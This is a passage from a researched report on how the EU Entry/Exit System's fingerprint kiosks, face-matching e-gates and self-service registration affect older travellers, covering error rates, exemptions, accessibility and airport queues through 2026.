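Neither study measured people using a kiosk without help. In the visa study, trained operators supervised the process, retook poor prints up to three times and kept the best image of each finger. The Portuguese authorities also collected prints in controlled conditions. Results are probably worse at an unattended kiosk, where nobody tells travellers to press harder or straighten their little finger, but the studies don't show how much worse.

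An average score of 49 also cannot be converted into a failure rate without knowing the EES pass mark, which the EU sets in separate technical specifications. If the pass mark were low enough, nearly everyone in the study would have passed.

Some published error rates for older people are alarming but are weak evidence about border checks. *What If My Face Gets Scanned Without Consent* (2026), a study of older people's experience of biometric payments, cites earlier work on fingerprint login for phones in which older users had an equal error rate of 30.4–35.8%. This is the error rate when the software is set to reject genuine users as often as it accepts impostors. It can't be used to predict how many older travellers will fail at the border, because a phone login is a different task on different equipment. The paper also gives a figure of 95.7% accuracy for younger users, but this comes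 from another study and is a different measure.

### What repeated tries can achieve

*Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/329*, which sets the technical rules for EES biometrics, recommends up to three attempts if the prints fall below the pass mark. How much the extra attempts help depends on why the first one failed and what the software does with the images.

Suppose all four fingers must pass, and each has an 80% chance of passing on any try. These numbers are invented, and the calculation treats every finger and try as independent.

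| Rule | Calculation | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| One try | 0.8⁴ | 41% |
| Three tries, and all four fingers must pass on the same try | 1 − (1 − 0.8⁴)³ | 79% |
| Three tries, keeping the best image of each finger | (1 − 0.2³)⁴ | 97% |

Keeping the best image of each finger across three attempts cuts the failure rate from 21% to 3% with the same fingers and scanner. The operators in the visa study used this method. The Commission's decision calls for all four fingers on every attempt, but it does not make clear whether software may combine images from different attempts.

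The two figures for three tries are too optimistic for people with damaged skin. A traveller who pressed too lightly has a real chance of doing better next time, but a scar or worn patch will still be there. In the extreme case, where 80% of fingers always pass and 20% never do, 41% of travellers succeed on the first try and the rest fail however many times they try.

The results for the four fingers are not really independent either, because someone with very dry skin on one finger probably has it on the others. This concentrates the failures in fewer people. More than 41% of travellers would therefore succeed on the first try, but those who failed would be more likely to fail again, and a fourth or fifth attempt would mostly add to their embarrassment.

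### Exemptions and poor prints

Article 17(4) of the EES Regulation exempts anyone "for whom fingerprinting is physically impossible" from giving fingerprints (consolidated text, EUR-Lex, 2021). If the problem is temporary, such as a bandaged hand, the guard records it and the traveller must give fingerprints when she leaves or next enters. The guard may ask her to explain the reason further.

The same paragraph requires countries to have "appropriate procedures guaranteeing the dignity of the person" when prints are difficult to take, without specifying what they are. A country could offer a chair or a private place, or limit the number of attempts, but Article 17 does not require any of these.

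A man who has lost both hands clearly qualifies for the exemption from fingerprinting. Worn fingertips are a harder case because the scanner usually records something, even if only a poor print. Under the Commission's decision, the EES stores prints that fall below the quality threshold and uses them to check the traveller on later visits. It also flags them so that guards can take new ones at the next crossing. A woman whose prints will never improve could face more failed attempts on every trip. A permanent exemption would spare her this, but a guard would first have to accept that fingerprinting her is impossible, not just difficult.

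Under these rules, guards can't turn anyone away for bad fingerprints alone. On later visits, they can check a traveller's face instead of her fingerprints, and if one check fails, Article 23 requires them to try the other. Someone with worn fingertips can therefore pass the face check instead (the next section covers how well face matching works for older people). If she fails both checks, guards can search for her file by name, date of birth and passport details.

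### What the official figures hide

The 978,940 fingerprint exemptions in the first quarter of 2026 are the closest figure to an official count of people who cannot give prints, but children under 12 could easily account for most of them. eu-LISA recorded about half as many, 492,345, between the launch on 12 October and the end of 2025. The increase probably reflects more border posts switching the system on, since refusals of entry more than doubled over the same period.

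The regulation requires eu-LISA to break down refusals by age and sex, but requires only a total for exemptions. That total may miss many older people with worn prints, because someone whose poor prints are stored in the system is not exempt. An estimate of how many people have trouble would need the number of adult exemptions and the number of flagged prints, both by age. eu-LISA could probably produce these figures easily, because the EES holds every traveller's date of birth.

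The Commission's target for failure to enrol, the share of registrations with inadequate biometrics, is zero. Blanco's 2021 eu-LISA presentation, *NFIQ 2 in the Context of the EES*, showed the system set up for zero failures and noted that countries could update low-quality data later. If the EES counts a registration with poor prints as a success, it can report no failures even when many travellers struggle at the scanner.

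The other target is a false rejection rate below 0.5% for fingerprints when the software wrongly accepts no more than 5 impostors in 10,000. This rate is an average over all travellers. Suppose one traveller in twenty is over 75, and the software wrongly rejects 5% of that group but only 0.1% of everyone else. The overall rate would be about 0.35%, which meets the target, even though the software would wrongly reject the older travellers fifty times as often. The decision requires eu-LISA to measure accuracy at least monthly but does not require results by age.

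Data coverage is also still uneven. The EES has formally operated in full since April, but *EU lets 9 Schengen countries delay full EES biometric checks* (Liang, 2026) reports that officials have informally let nine countries delay full biometric checks. Some older visitors have therefore not had to use the scanner for now. According to VisasNews, the Commission has acknowledged that some countries had difficulty registering biometrics properly during the roll-out, but its statement covers travellers of all ages.

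### What travellers report

*Older Britons struggle with EES due to faded fingerprints* gathered accounts from readers of The Connexion, a newspaper for English speakers in France. One woman, aged 72, flew from London to Rome in late May. She tried five times to register her fingerprints, two more than the Commission recommends, and failed each time. She then had to join a very long queue for an officer. The account does not mention anyone stepping in to help.

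A man had passed through the EES several times, but e-gates kept showing him an error and sending him to a guard. On his latest trip, a guard showed him that the system had no print for his right little finger, which he had once injured. He also contacted an EU information service, which told him about the exemption. Next time, he plans to try his left hand, or to go straight to a guard if the queue is shorter. Using his left hand may make things worse, because the Commission's decision allows it at registration only if the right hand gives no usable print, and later checks must use the same hand as at registration.

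The third account, from an 80-year-old woman collecting a French passport at her town hall, does not involve a border or the EES. The scanner repeatedly failed on both hands. Staff eventually worked out that an arthritic finger was the cause, and one of them held it straight while she followed the scanner's instructions. This worked, "after much lost dignity", in her words. Without that help, more attempts would probably have achieved little.

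The accounts of these three people, who chose to write to a newspaper, show that such failures happen and how they feel, but not how common they are. Nobody seems to have checked the technical cause of the failure in Rome. The Connexion also reports that the Commission has not set a uniform procedure for people whose prints a kiosk cannot read, so the woman whose scan failed in Rome might have a quite different experience in Lisbon.

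### Touchless scanners and simpler fixes

A touchless scanner photographs the fingers, so dry skin doesn't have to press evenly against glass. Both research teams suggested that this could help older people. Galbally and colleagues added that the idea still needed a proper test, with older people and younger adults using both touchless and contact scanners. No such test seems to have appeared since.

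Existing tests give mixed results. NIST (2020) evaluated six commercial touchless products. Touch scanners were better at matching prints to images in a database, but touchless ones improved when they scanned several fingers, according to Security Magazine's *NIST Study Measures Performance Accuracy of Contactless Fingerprinting Tech*. In the 2026 laboratory study, touch prints were usually the most stable. Touchless phone photographs took about 45 seconds a finger, compared with about 30 for a series of touch images. Those times include several images of each finger for research, so a commercial kiosk could be much faster.

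The most encouraging claim about worn skin comes from John Callahan, then chief technology officer of the vendor Veridium. Biometric Update's *EAB tackles future of fingerprint biometrics image quality assessment* quotes him as saying that touchless capture performed well on worn prints in a 2018 study in India. He also said that Pakistan's identity authority had paused its use of touchless prints because of questions about enrolment and NFIQ-2.

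Those questions apply to the EES too. In 2021 Blanco listed touchless prints among the kinds that NFIQ-2 was not ready to assess, and by 2024 its developers had still trained it only on flat prints from optical scanners. The EES could reject a good touchless image because it differs from the images used to train NFIQ-2. Travellers who registered on a glass scanner would also need their touchless images to match their older touch prints.

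Development of touchless scanners continues despite these problems. An EU-funded project called CAST was working on one that records four fingers in three dimensions, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, which covers the year to February 2025. IDEMIA, a French biometrics company, already offers touchless capture as an option on its EES kiosk. Thales, another French company, reports that NIST selected its phone-based system for the FastCAP testing programme. That system is for police and other officials who hold the phone themselves, so success there would not show that an 80-year-old could use a touchless kiosk alone. Someone with a tremor may also find it harder to hold a hand steady in the air than to rest it on glass.

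Some cheaper changes need no new kind of sensor. Beslay and colleagues suggested moisturising dry fingertips before a scan, but they did not test this, and oily skin can also spoil an image. The EES accepts images at twice the usual resolution, which might help capture the finer ridges that many women have. A curved or angled plate could make it easier to place the ring and little fingers. Scanning fingers one at a time would probably improve image quality, but it would slow the queue.

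Software that keeps the best image of each finger seems the most worthwhile option, because it requires no extra effort from the traveller and can help people whose scan quality varies between attempts. It would do little for someone with a permanently worn fingertip. In that case, the kiosk could stop after three attempts and call a guard, who could record an exemption or check the traveller's identity by face.

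## Face matching and automated gates

A traveller whose fingerprints fail can still prove who she is with her face, which is the main thing most e-gates check. Old age affects face matching much less than fingerprint scanning. Using the gate is harder for older people, because they have to place a passport, find the right spot, look into a camera and follow a screen, usually alone and with people waiting behind them.

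### From passport to open door

Suppose the 78-year-old British woman finds an e-gate at Málaga that accepts her passport. She lays the photo page on a glass reader. The machine reads the two lines of letters and numbers at the bottom of the page, uses them to unlock the passport's chip, and copies her portrait from the chip.

Next, the gate checks that nobody has altered the data on the chip, a step called passive authentication. The country that issued the passport added a digital signature, a code that only that country could have produced from exactly those data. If a forger replaced the portrait, the signature would no longer match. The gate needs a certificate from the issuing country to check the signature, so a genuine passport can fail if the certificate is missing or the country made a mistake when it wrote the data to the chip.

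A camera then photographs her face. Software turns this photo and the portrait from the chip into two lists of numbers. It is designed to produce similar lists for two pictures of the same person. It then calculates a similarity score, as with fingerprints. If the score reaches the threshold and the database checks raise no problem, the door opens. Otherwise, she goes to a guard.

eu-LISA's *Smart Borders Pilot Project* (2015) is the best public account of how these steps go wrong in practice. About 58,000 travellers from outside the EU volunteered for the pilot at 18 border crossings in 12 countries, and seven of the crossings tested e-gates. Errors in reading the chip were the most common cause of failure. The signature check worked nearly every time for most passports, but problems with particular nationalities and issue dates meant that up to 26% of passports had to go to a guard. These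 failures are unrelated to the traveller's age or skill, though someone who is already unsure of machines may well assume that she did something wrong.

When the gate read the chip successfully, it still rejected the traveller's face in 6–11% of cases. eu-LISA did not break this rate down by age. The software is also more than a decade old, which matters a great deal in face matching.

### Setting the threshold

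Two photos of the same person are never identical, and two strangers can look alike, so some scores will fall on the wrong side of any threshold. In an invented example, genuine travellers score 80 on average and impostors 30, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. One group of genuine travellers averages only 75, perhaps because their passport photos are old.

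| Threshold | Impostors accepted | Typical travellers rejected | Lower-scoring travellers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 1 in 160 | 0.6% | 2.3% |
| 60 | 1 in 740 | 2.3% | 6.7% |
| 65 | 1 in 4,300 | 6.7% | 15.9% |

Raising the threshold from 55 to 65 makes the gate about 27 times better at stopping impostors, but it rejects 11 times as many typical travellers. It also widens the gap in rejection rates between typical travellers and people whose faces already match poorly, from under 2 percentage points to about 9.

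An operator can't easily set a more lenient threshold for some travellers than for others. According to *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) from NIST, which runs the main public tests of face recognition, a system normally uses one fixed threshold because it can't adjust to the person in front of the camera. Most people at an e-gate are who they say they are, so false rejections will far outnumber false acceptances. But a false acceptance can be much more serious, and operators usually choose the threshold with security in mind.

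Frontex's guidelines recommend that gates accept no more than 0.1% of impostors. Three of the seven pilot sites met this limit, one allowed 0.2%, and three allowed 1%. A traveller with a borderline score could therefore have used the same passport at two airports and passed at one but failed at the other.

In *Face Recognition*, Patrick Grother of NIST (2026) ran two photos of John Lennon, taken about five years apart, through several algorithms. One from 2014 gave the pair a similarity score that 0.2% of comparisons between different people also reach. A gate using that algorithm would have accepted Lennon if it was set to let through 1% of impostors, but rejected him if it was set to let through 0.1%. With another 2014 algorithm, nearly half of all impostors would have scored as high as he did. With algorithms from 2024 and 2025, fewer than one impostor in two million would reach Lennon's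 score, so he would pass at any setting a border is likely to use.

Better software helps travellers more than a looser threshold does, because it separates genuine travellers' scores from impostors' scores and leaves fewer people near the threshold. *State of the Art in Biometrics*, a set of NIST slides by Grother, Ngan and Watson, reports that one American developer's algorithms falsely rejected 28% of people in 2017 and under 0.2% in 2023. Both figures are for a threshold that accepts one impostor in a million, a thousand times stricter than Frontex's limit.

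### Old faces and old photos

A traveller's age is separate from the age of their passport photo. A woman of 78 who renewed her passport last month has a new photo, while a man of 40 in the last year of a ten-year passport has one that is at least nine years old.

NIST's latest results separate the effect of a person's age from the effect of the time between photos. Grother reports on 3.8 million searches of a collection of 1.6 million photos of people entering the United States by air. NIST balanced the searches by sex, age group and the time between the two photos, which ranged from 10 to 15 years. Software was most accurate for people aged 30 to 60 in the first photo. Misses rose slowly as the time between photos increased.

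Teenagers did worst, because their faces change fastest. Ten years after a first photo in the early teens, one 2024 algorithm failed to match 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men. *Face Recognition Performance* (2017) cites earlier studies that also found young faces harder to match than old ones, and that accuracy falls as photos age.

People over 60 still did less well than middle-aged people. It is harder to tell how much less well very old people do, because the oldest group in the test covers ages 60 to 99, and a fit 62-year-old may have little in common with a 90-year-old.

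These miss rates also overstate how often an e-gate would fail to match a traveller. The software had to find the right person among 1.6 million photos, while a gate only has to compare a traveller with her own passport photo. A British adult's passport lasts ten years, so its photo gets only about as old as the low end of NIST's range. A photo in the EES file could become older than that if regular trips keep extending the file and nobody updates the picture.

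Illness may matter more than the passage of time. Grother lists injury among the remaining causes of error, along with very poor images, long gaps between photos, and photos of children. A stroke, facial surgery or severe weight loss could plausibly change someone's appearance more in a month than ten years of ordinary ageing would. All of these are more common in old age, but a 50-year-old with the same change would have the same trouble. A new passport photo would probably solve it at either age.

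### Is there still a gap for older adults?

There probably is one, but with current software it should be small. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that, in one round of NIST's tests, an algorithm ranked 112th out of more than 350 on one set of border photos falsely rejected 1.08% of pairs of photos of the same person, again at one false match in a million. At the settings that gates use, the same algorithm would reject fewer people, and the leading ones reject fewer still.

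NIST does not give the figures needed to tell whether e-gates wrongly reject older travellers more often than younger ones. Its *FRTE Demographics* covers one-to-one comparisons, the kind that e-gates make, and includes photos from airport immigration desks. It compares false match rates for people over 65 and people aged 20 to 35, but it breaks down false rejections by region of birth rather than age. NIST's companion guide to its search tests notes that age has an effect but does not cover it.

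Older evidence gives a rough upper limit on how much false rejection rates differ between demographic groups. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) tested 189 algorithms on 18 million images and found that these rates usually differed by a factor of less than three. With the poorer photos from border crossings, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had more false rejections, and the gap was wider among older people. An older woman from Ghana may therefore have been falsely rejected more often than her age or birthplace alone would suggest.

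If a modern gate wrongly rejected 0.5% of middle-aged travellers and, pessimistically, three times that share of older ones, older people would face one extra rejection in every hundred crossings. This inequality is worth fixing, but many older travellers would never experience it. A gate that still runs software from 2014 could be far worse, and travellers cannot tell which kind they are using. Grother identifies outdated algorithms as a risk and urges operators to replace them regularly.

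The 2019 tests also found more false matches among older people and children. If the passport of the woman at Málaga were stolen, this would make it somewhat easier for another woman of about her age to use it, though it would not delay the owner herself.

Excellent results in these tests do not guarantee that a gate works well, because NIST runs the algorithms on stored photos. Grother and colleagues point out that such tests do not measure how often a camera rejects people. The error rate therefore leaves out anyone who stood in the wrong place, so that the camera never took a usable photo of them.

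A gate's false rejection rate depends partly on its photo quality checks. A gate that discards blurred or badly lit photos will have fewer false rejections than one that accepts every photo, but it will record failures to capture where the other records none. Travellers are sent to a guard after either kind of failure, so a manufacturer's low false rejection rate means little without the failure-to-capture rate.

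### Standing in the right place

According to eu-LISA's *Smart Borders Pilot* (2015), a brochure on the same trial, a gate crossing took between 14 and 41 seconds on average, depending on the site. This was the time from when the traveller put the passport on the reader until the door opened. The averages left out everyone whose passport the machine could not read, and therefore some of the people who struggled most. In the full report, gates were faster than manual booths at almost all sites, while the brochure describes the times as comparable. The gates handled only departures, and at most sites a guard still had to stamp the passport afterwards.

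In the pilot's face tests, copying the portrait from the chip took no more than 3.5 seconds on average at air, sea and road crossings. Taking a live photo took about 5.5 seconds, and comparing the two images took less than a second. Even allowing for the signature check, travellers probably spent much of a 41-second crossing working out what to do. Any time limit on an attempt will therefore be hardest on people who read slowly, move slowly or have never used a gate before.

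The design of the gate affects how much travellers have to work out at once. In a one-step gate, the traveller does everything in one place, and the machine can photograph her while it reads her passport. In a two-step gate, the machine reads her passport outside, and the first door opens only if that works. She then goes in to be photographed. One-step gates were faster in the pilot. A two-step gate might suit a nervous traveller better, since she can do one task at a time and learns of any passport problem before going in. But she also has to pick up her passport, walk on and find a second position. eu-LISA did not compare how older people managed with the two designs.

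Travellers need a steady hand to place the passport, because the page has to stay still until the machine has read it. This is also harder for people who use a walking stick, because they have only one hand free. A slot or raised edge that holds the passport in place would help more than a longer time limit.

Camera height matters because a face photographed from above or below looks different from a passport portrait. NIST warns that a camera nobody has adjusted for very tall or very short people can increase false rejections, and Grother and colleagues add wheelchair users to the groups at risk. If a seated woman looks straight ahead with her eyes 40 cm below a fixed camera one metre away, the camera photographs her from about 22 degrees above. Grother gives a range of 5 degrees up or down for reliable face recognition.

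She can correct this by tilting her head back, unless she has a stiff neck or a curved spine. Good software may recognise her even if she doesn't. In a demonstration, Grother used about 15 recent algorithms to search for his own face among 12 million others, and they found him even in a photo with his head turned 60 degrees to the side. But a gate may reject a photo of a tilted face as poor quality before the matching software compares it.

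The obvious solution is a camera that moves to the traveller's height. In the pilot, face matching with automatic height adjustment worked well, often better than at manual booths. That result came from self-service kiosks, not gates, but there is little reason to think gates would be different.

Poor lighting was the main problem with the gates' surroundings. A window behind the traveller or a dim hall spoils the photo, and the gates' live photos were generally worse than the portraits on the chips. eu-LISA thought airports could easily fix the lighting by adding or blocking light. This would help travellers of every age and require no effort from them.

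Border guards at several sites reported that many travellers had difficulty with the gates and needed guidance, especially the first time, and that language was sometimes a barrier. A traveller with poor eyesight who has to take off her glasses for the photo may not be able to read the next instruction. Spoken instructions would help her but not someone who is hard of hearing, so a gate needs both spoken and written instructions.

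About 84% of travellers who answered a survey after using the gates were satisfied and 11% were dissatisfied. Since both the trial and the survey were voluntary, the people most likely to avoid a machine were probably underrepresented.

### One person at a time

An e-gate has to stop a second person from slipping through behind the first. Many gates do this with two sets of doors and sensors that detect an extra person between them. In the pilot, the sensors sometimes registered large backpacks and other luggage as a second passenger, which was a particular concern at ports and railway stations.

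If a backpack can do this, a walking frame or wheelchair presumably can too. A wheelchair may not fit through a narrow gate, and a gate that is wide enough needs sensors that can distinguish a wheelchair from an intruder.

Carers are a harder problem because they really are a second person. A man with dementia may manage the passport and the camera if his wife stands beside him and tells him where to look. If the gate admits only one person at a time, she has to send him through alone or call out instructions through the glass from behind him. If she goes first and his attempt fails, they end up on opposite sides of the border. Couples like this will usually do better at a staffed desk, unless the gate has a two-person mode that checks both passports and both faces.

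### Irises are no easy way out

Border checks could also identify travellers by the iris, the coloured ring around the pupil, which does not wear down the way fingertips do. The pilot tried this at five crossings. With fixed cameras at sea and road borders, capturing the irises took no more than four seconds on average. Hand-held equipment took up to 20 seconds longer and worked poorly in heat and in very bright or dim light.

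But older people had difficulty registering their irises. eu-LISA does not say how many, or why. Drooping eyelids and small pupils may be why, since both are common in old age and hide part of the iris. The EES does not use irises, so visitors to Spain will not have this problem, but it weakens the case for using irises in place of worn fingerprints.

### Accessible gates or a helping hand

FastPass, an EU-funded research project, set out to design a standard e-gate for Europe. In the forum post *Self-Service Passport Gates at Airports*, ChrisatFastPass asked members of the disability charity Scope for advice and said the gates should work for everyone, especially people with limited mobility or dexterity. People within the project disagreed a good deal about whether that was the right aim. Few European airports had gates that disabled people could use, and most offered them an assistance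 service instead.

The Oxford Internet Institute's *Assessing the need to make e-gates accessible to people with disabilities* (2015) summarises two researchers' interviews with people with various disabilities, disability organisations, gate engineers, politicians and airport managers, and their online survey of 139 disabled people across Europe. A significant number of disabled passengers would use an adapted gate, either alone or with a travelling companion. Disabled passengers, their organisations and politicians saw access as a matter of fundamental rights. Border managers and standards bodies also favoured accessible gates, and the researchers thought that engineers could build them.

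The case for assistance is still reasonable. The researchers themselves expected that some disabled people would always need it. A trained person can deal with combinations of problems that no designer foresaw, and money spent on rebuilding gates cannot be spent on staff. An airport with few disabled passengers might serve them better with a good helper than with a special gate that breaks down.

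But an assistance service makes a person wait for somebody else in order to do what other passengers do alone. It also does nothing for the many older people who would not call themselves disabled and would never ask for it, although a lower camera and a larger screen would let them through without trouble. The two approaches can exist side by side, and the FastPass findings support building better gates more than they support removing the helpers. (The legal duties on accessible design come up in the section on staff and manual lanes.)

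The survey's summary gives no percentages, so "significant" could mean a quarter of respondents or nearly all. Disabled people who fill in an online questionnaire are probably more comfortable with technology than disabled people in general. The survey also asked about disability, not age, and someone who has used a wheelchair since childhood may be far more confident at a gate than someone who started at 80.

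Even so, it is a useful reminder that people with impairments do not always want a human to take over. A working gate spares someone with bad knees a long wait in a queue. Someone who is hard of hearing can look into a camera instead of straining to follow questions through a glass partition. A wheelchair user who can get through unaided does not have to explain herself to anyone.

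## Self-service kiosks and the queue for a border guard

Using a kiosk takes more steps than using an e-gate. The traveller may also have to give fingerprints and answer questions, and she usually still has to see a border guard afterwards. A kiosk helps an older traveller only if she can complete the session and the wait for the guard is bearable.

### A first session

Suppose the 78-year-old British woman lands at a Spanish airport with kiosks and has never registered in the EES. Screens differ between countries and manufacturers, so the session below is a composite. The mistakes in it are easy to make in each task, but they are not based on a count of real errors.

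| Screen | What she does | How a first-time user can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Touches a flag or the name of a language | Touches the wrong one and cannot read how to go back |
| Passport | Lays the photo page on the reader until the machine has read the chip | Lays down the wrong page, or picks the passport up too soon |
| Questions | Answers questions about her stay and her money | Takes "enough money" to mean the cash in her purse |
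| Face | Stands at the right distance and looks into the camera | Looks at her own picture on the screen instead |
| Fingerprints | Presses four fingers of her right hand on the glass | Uses the wrong hand, or lifts it before the scan ends |
| Result | Reads where to go next | Walks off early, forgets her passport or joins the wrong queue |

According to *Entry/Exit System update*, a guide from the British consumer organisation Which?, visitors may have to say how long they are staying and whether they can pay for the trip. Eurostar also asked about travel insurance when it introduced the EES, but dropped that question and others for the time being.

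Most of these slips delay the traveller by a few seconds, because the kiosk can show the instruction again. A wrong answer is harder to catch, since the software cannot detect that she misunderstood the question. A guard who sees the answer can ask her about it. Which? found no case of a guard refusing a British passport holder over an answer about money.

A kiosk photo can take much longer than it should. Boland, in *‘Border control chaos’*, an eyewitness account from Palma airport in April 2026, describes a mother trying for several minutes to photograph her young son while the screens showed the final call for her flight. She could not get his height and distance right, and the border guard did not help. Older travellers who have trouble with the height of an e-gate camera could get stuck in the same way.

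### The 2015 kiosk trials

eu-LISA tested kiosks during its 2015 pilot at the airports of Lisbon and Madrid and the port of Helsinki. It also tried checks ahead of the border at a road crossing in Estonia, but too few people took part in the land trials to support any conclusion. The kiosks read passports and took fingerprints about as well as the equipment at staffed booths. Travellers who had used one then spent up to 35 seconds less with the guard, including the time for scanning four fingers.

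This saves time for the guard but not for the traveller, who still has to give her fingerprints and now has to work out how to do it herself. A slow traveller takes up none of the guard's time if she finishes alone, but a failed session can take up a lot. If each successful session saves a guard 35 seconds and each failed one takes two extra minutes to sort out, the kiosks save guards time only when fewer than about 23% of sessions fail. The two-minute figure is invented and 35 seconds was the best result, so the real break-even point could be lower.

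Border guards told eu-LISA that travellers in general "almost always need guidance" when they first use a self-service system. By their account, an older woman who needs help at her first kiosk is a typical first-time user, and an airport that provides no helpers leaves nearly all such users without the guidance they need.

eu-LISA also wanted people to supervise the kiosks for security, mainly so that nobody could register without authorisation. If an airport has to post someone there anyway, having that person help travellers may add little to the cost. One attendant can't watch a row of machines closely while straightening somebody's fingers, however, so a busy hall would need more than one.

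The pilot's 89% satisfaction figure covers the whole trial, including fingerprinting at booths, iris scans and e-gates. Only about half of the travellers gave feedback, so roughly 45% of all participants are known to have been satisfied, and the views of those who gave no feedback are unknown. All the participants had volunteered, whereas the EES is compulsory.

eu-LISA published grades for the kiosks instead of exact completion rates, and the top grade required only that more than 70% of travellers complete the process without errors. A kiosk could thus earn full marks while more than a quarter of its users made mistakes. That may be a reasonable standard for a prototype. At an airport where 300 people an hour use the machines, it would mean up to 90 people an hour with a problem.

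The brochure says that people of all ages took part but does not report kiosk results by age. To find out how older travellers manage, researchers would have to give people in their seventies and eighties a complete session on a real kiosk, with a younger group for comparison, and record how many finished without help and how long they took. They should also invite people who rarely go online, because they are unlikely to volunteer at an airport. The pilot could not have tested a complete session because eu-LISA did not build a central database for it, so nobody had to wait while a kiosk searched for an earlier file.

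### From the launch to December 2026

The EES started on 12 October 2025 at some crossing points and spread to the rest over six months. By December, the airport association ACI EUROPE was reporting that border checks took up to 70% longer and that waits reached three hours at busy times, according to International Airport Review. Also in December, Lisbon suspended the system for three months after waits reportedly reached seven hours, according to Newswav's *EU’s Entry/Exit System rollout delayed until September*.

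Authorities could relieve a queue by suspending the EES fully, so that guards went back to stamping passports, or partially, so that guards skipped the fingerprints and photos but still used the rest of the system. In late March 2026, A4E, an association of European airlines, and ACI EUROPE said that authorities at most airports were using both measures at peak times, and that waits still regularly reached two hours.

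Full suspension ended when the EES went into full operation on 10 April. Partial suspension remained available for up to another 150 days, according to Travel Extra's *EU member states to postpone Entry/Exit System until Autumn*. Each suspension could last up to six hours, according to The Connexion's *Is the EU set to relax September’s strict EES implementation?*.

The first day of full operation went badly at several airports. A4E's *Entry Exit System disruptions on first day of full operations* (2026) reported waits of two to three hours. One flight to the UK left without 51 passengers. Another had nobody on board when the gate was due to close, and 12 passengers were still missing an hour and a half later. In Milan, more than 100 passengers missed a flight to Manchester after queuing for three hours, according to Boland. EasyJet offered them free seats on a flight five days later.

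On 1 July, airports and airlines appealed to the president of the European Commission. ACI EUROPE's *Open Letter to President of The European Commission* (2026) reports waits of up to five hours and passengers queuing outside terminals and on exposed aprons, the paved areas where aircraft park. It lists elderly passengers and people with reduced mobility among those affected, but gives no figures for them. Two days later, the EU's migration commissioner, Magnus Brunner, promised extra help for struggling countries, according to PAX News' *EU promises action after border checks trigger airport delays* (2026).

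The Commission nevertheless refused to suspend the system. It said that about 20 of some 1,500 crossing points were having difficulties, according to EMN Belgium's *European Commission rejects calls to suspend the Entry/Exit System*. That count doesn't show how many travellers were affected, because crossing points vary greatly in size. If the 20 include several of the largest holiday airports, they could handle a large share of all travellers. The Commission also objected that suspensions could upset the calculation of how long visitors may stay. This objection is serious, since a missing entry or exit record can make an innocent traveller look like an overstayer.

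Partial suspension officially expired on 6 September. The following day, *European border queues lengthen as ees flexibility rules expire* (Corry, 2026) reported queues of 150 minutes in Prague and 41 minutes in Paris. But enforcement remained uneven. Officials had reportedly let nine countries delay full checks, including France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Portugal. The Commission did not say publicly which governments it was talking to or what it would allow. *EES border checks tighten (in theory) today* (Rowland, 2026) reported that Dover had not begun taking biometrics from ferry passengers. Eurostar was asking only some of its premium passengers and frequent travellers to register. British pensioners could still avoid the kiosks for a while by driving to France.

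The airline association IATA asked for partial suspension to continue until late March 2027, according to Business Travel News Europe's *Travel groups urge EU to extend flexible EES rules until 2027*. Liang (2026) reported in *Airlines, airports demand overhaul of EU biometric border checks* that airlines and airports proposed six changes to the system in October. They wanted simpler biometric checks and more registration before arrival. On 2 December, Cudahy (2026) reported in *EES waits at Europe airports 'unacceptable,' travel sector says* that the industry considered the continuing waits unacceptable.

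Travellers can already register before arrival, but only for trips to Sweden or Portugal. With the EU's Travel to Europe app, they can enter their passport details, upload a photo and answer the kiosk's questions up to 72 hours ahead. Extending the app to more countries would help many older people who have a smartphone, since they could take their time at home and ask a relative about a confusing question. Those without a smartphone would benefit only if the app shortened the queue for everyone, and would be worse off if airports removed kiosks or closed booths because of it.

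### Seventy seconds and three hours

The Commission says the EES shortens waits. European Commission (2026) explains that returning visitors need only a quick verification, which should speed up checks. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission welcomes the fully operational Entry/Exit System* repeats the Commission's claim that registering a traveller takes 70 seconds on average when the system works at full capacity. In June, a spokesperson blamed long waits mostly on airlines that schedule many flights close together.

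The 70 seconds and the waits of several hours can both be right. Boland, in *Warning*, an article from July 2026, describes four or five planes leaving Spain for the UK at about the same time, with close to 1,000 people to check. At Palma, five or six booths were open to British passengers for most of the time that Boland was there. Corry reports that checks went from 20 seconds per passenger to 90. If everyone arrives at once and six guards work without a pause, the last person in the queue waits as follows:

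| Guard's time per passenger | Wait for the last of 1,000 passengers |
|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 56 minutes |
| 35 seconds | 1 hour 37 minutes |
| 70 seconds | 3 hours 14 minutes |
| 90 seconds | 4 hours 10 minutes |

The Commission is right that bunched flights matter, because the same passengers spread over a day would hardly wait. But airlines bunched their flights before the EES too, and the longer check turns a one-hour wait into a three-hour wait. In the table, a kiosk that took 35 seconds off a 70-second check would halve the wait. The calculation is rough, since the 70 seconds may include time at a kiosk and passengers who have already registered should take less time.

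Waits may well shorten as more visitors register. Uku Särekanno, a deputy executive director of Frontex, called the first registration the most challenging part and expected the situation to stabilise in one or two years, according to Euronews (2026). By summer 2026 the EES had recorded more than 110 million crossings by 52 million travellers, according to the EPP Group, a political group in the European Parliament. That is about two crossings each, or one arrival and one departure, so a large share of arrivals must have been first registrations, which is consistent with Särekanno's forecast.

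The improvement will not reach everyone equally. Because EES files expire, a woman who visits her sister in Spain every four years will be a first-time user on every trip. She will also be older each time, with no practice in between. Someone whom guards let through during a partial suspension has not yet given any biometrics, so her first full session could come on her next trip.

### What a long wait does to older people

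No public figures show whether older travellers wait longer than younger ones. The law does not require eu-LISA to include waiting times in its quarterly statistics (eu-LISA, 2026). Frontex told Boland that it "doesn't collect data on the waiting time of non-EU nationals". The Commission does not release figures on which airports have the worst queues.

Boland therefore went through more than 100 travel forums and listed the 11 airports that came up most often in complaints about departures, including Alicante, Málaga, Palma and Tenerife South. The list is useful to someone choosing a flight, but forum posts and answers to a newspaper's call for stories are not random samples. People who waited three hours are more likely to write than people who waited ten minutes, and a busy airport will attract more complaints than a quiet one with the same delays. The method is also especially likely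 to miss the oldest travellers, because people who never go online don't post on forums. Boland's estimate that thousands of British passengers have probably missed flights is plausible, given the cases in Milan and elsewhere, but it is not based on a count.

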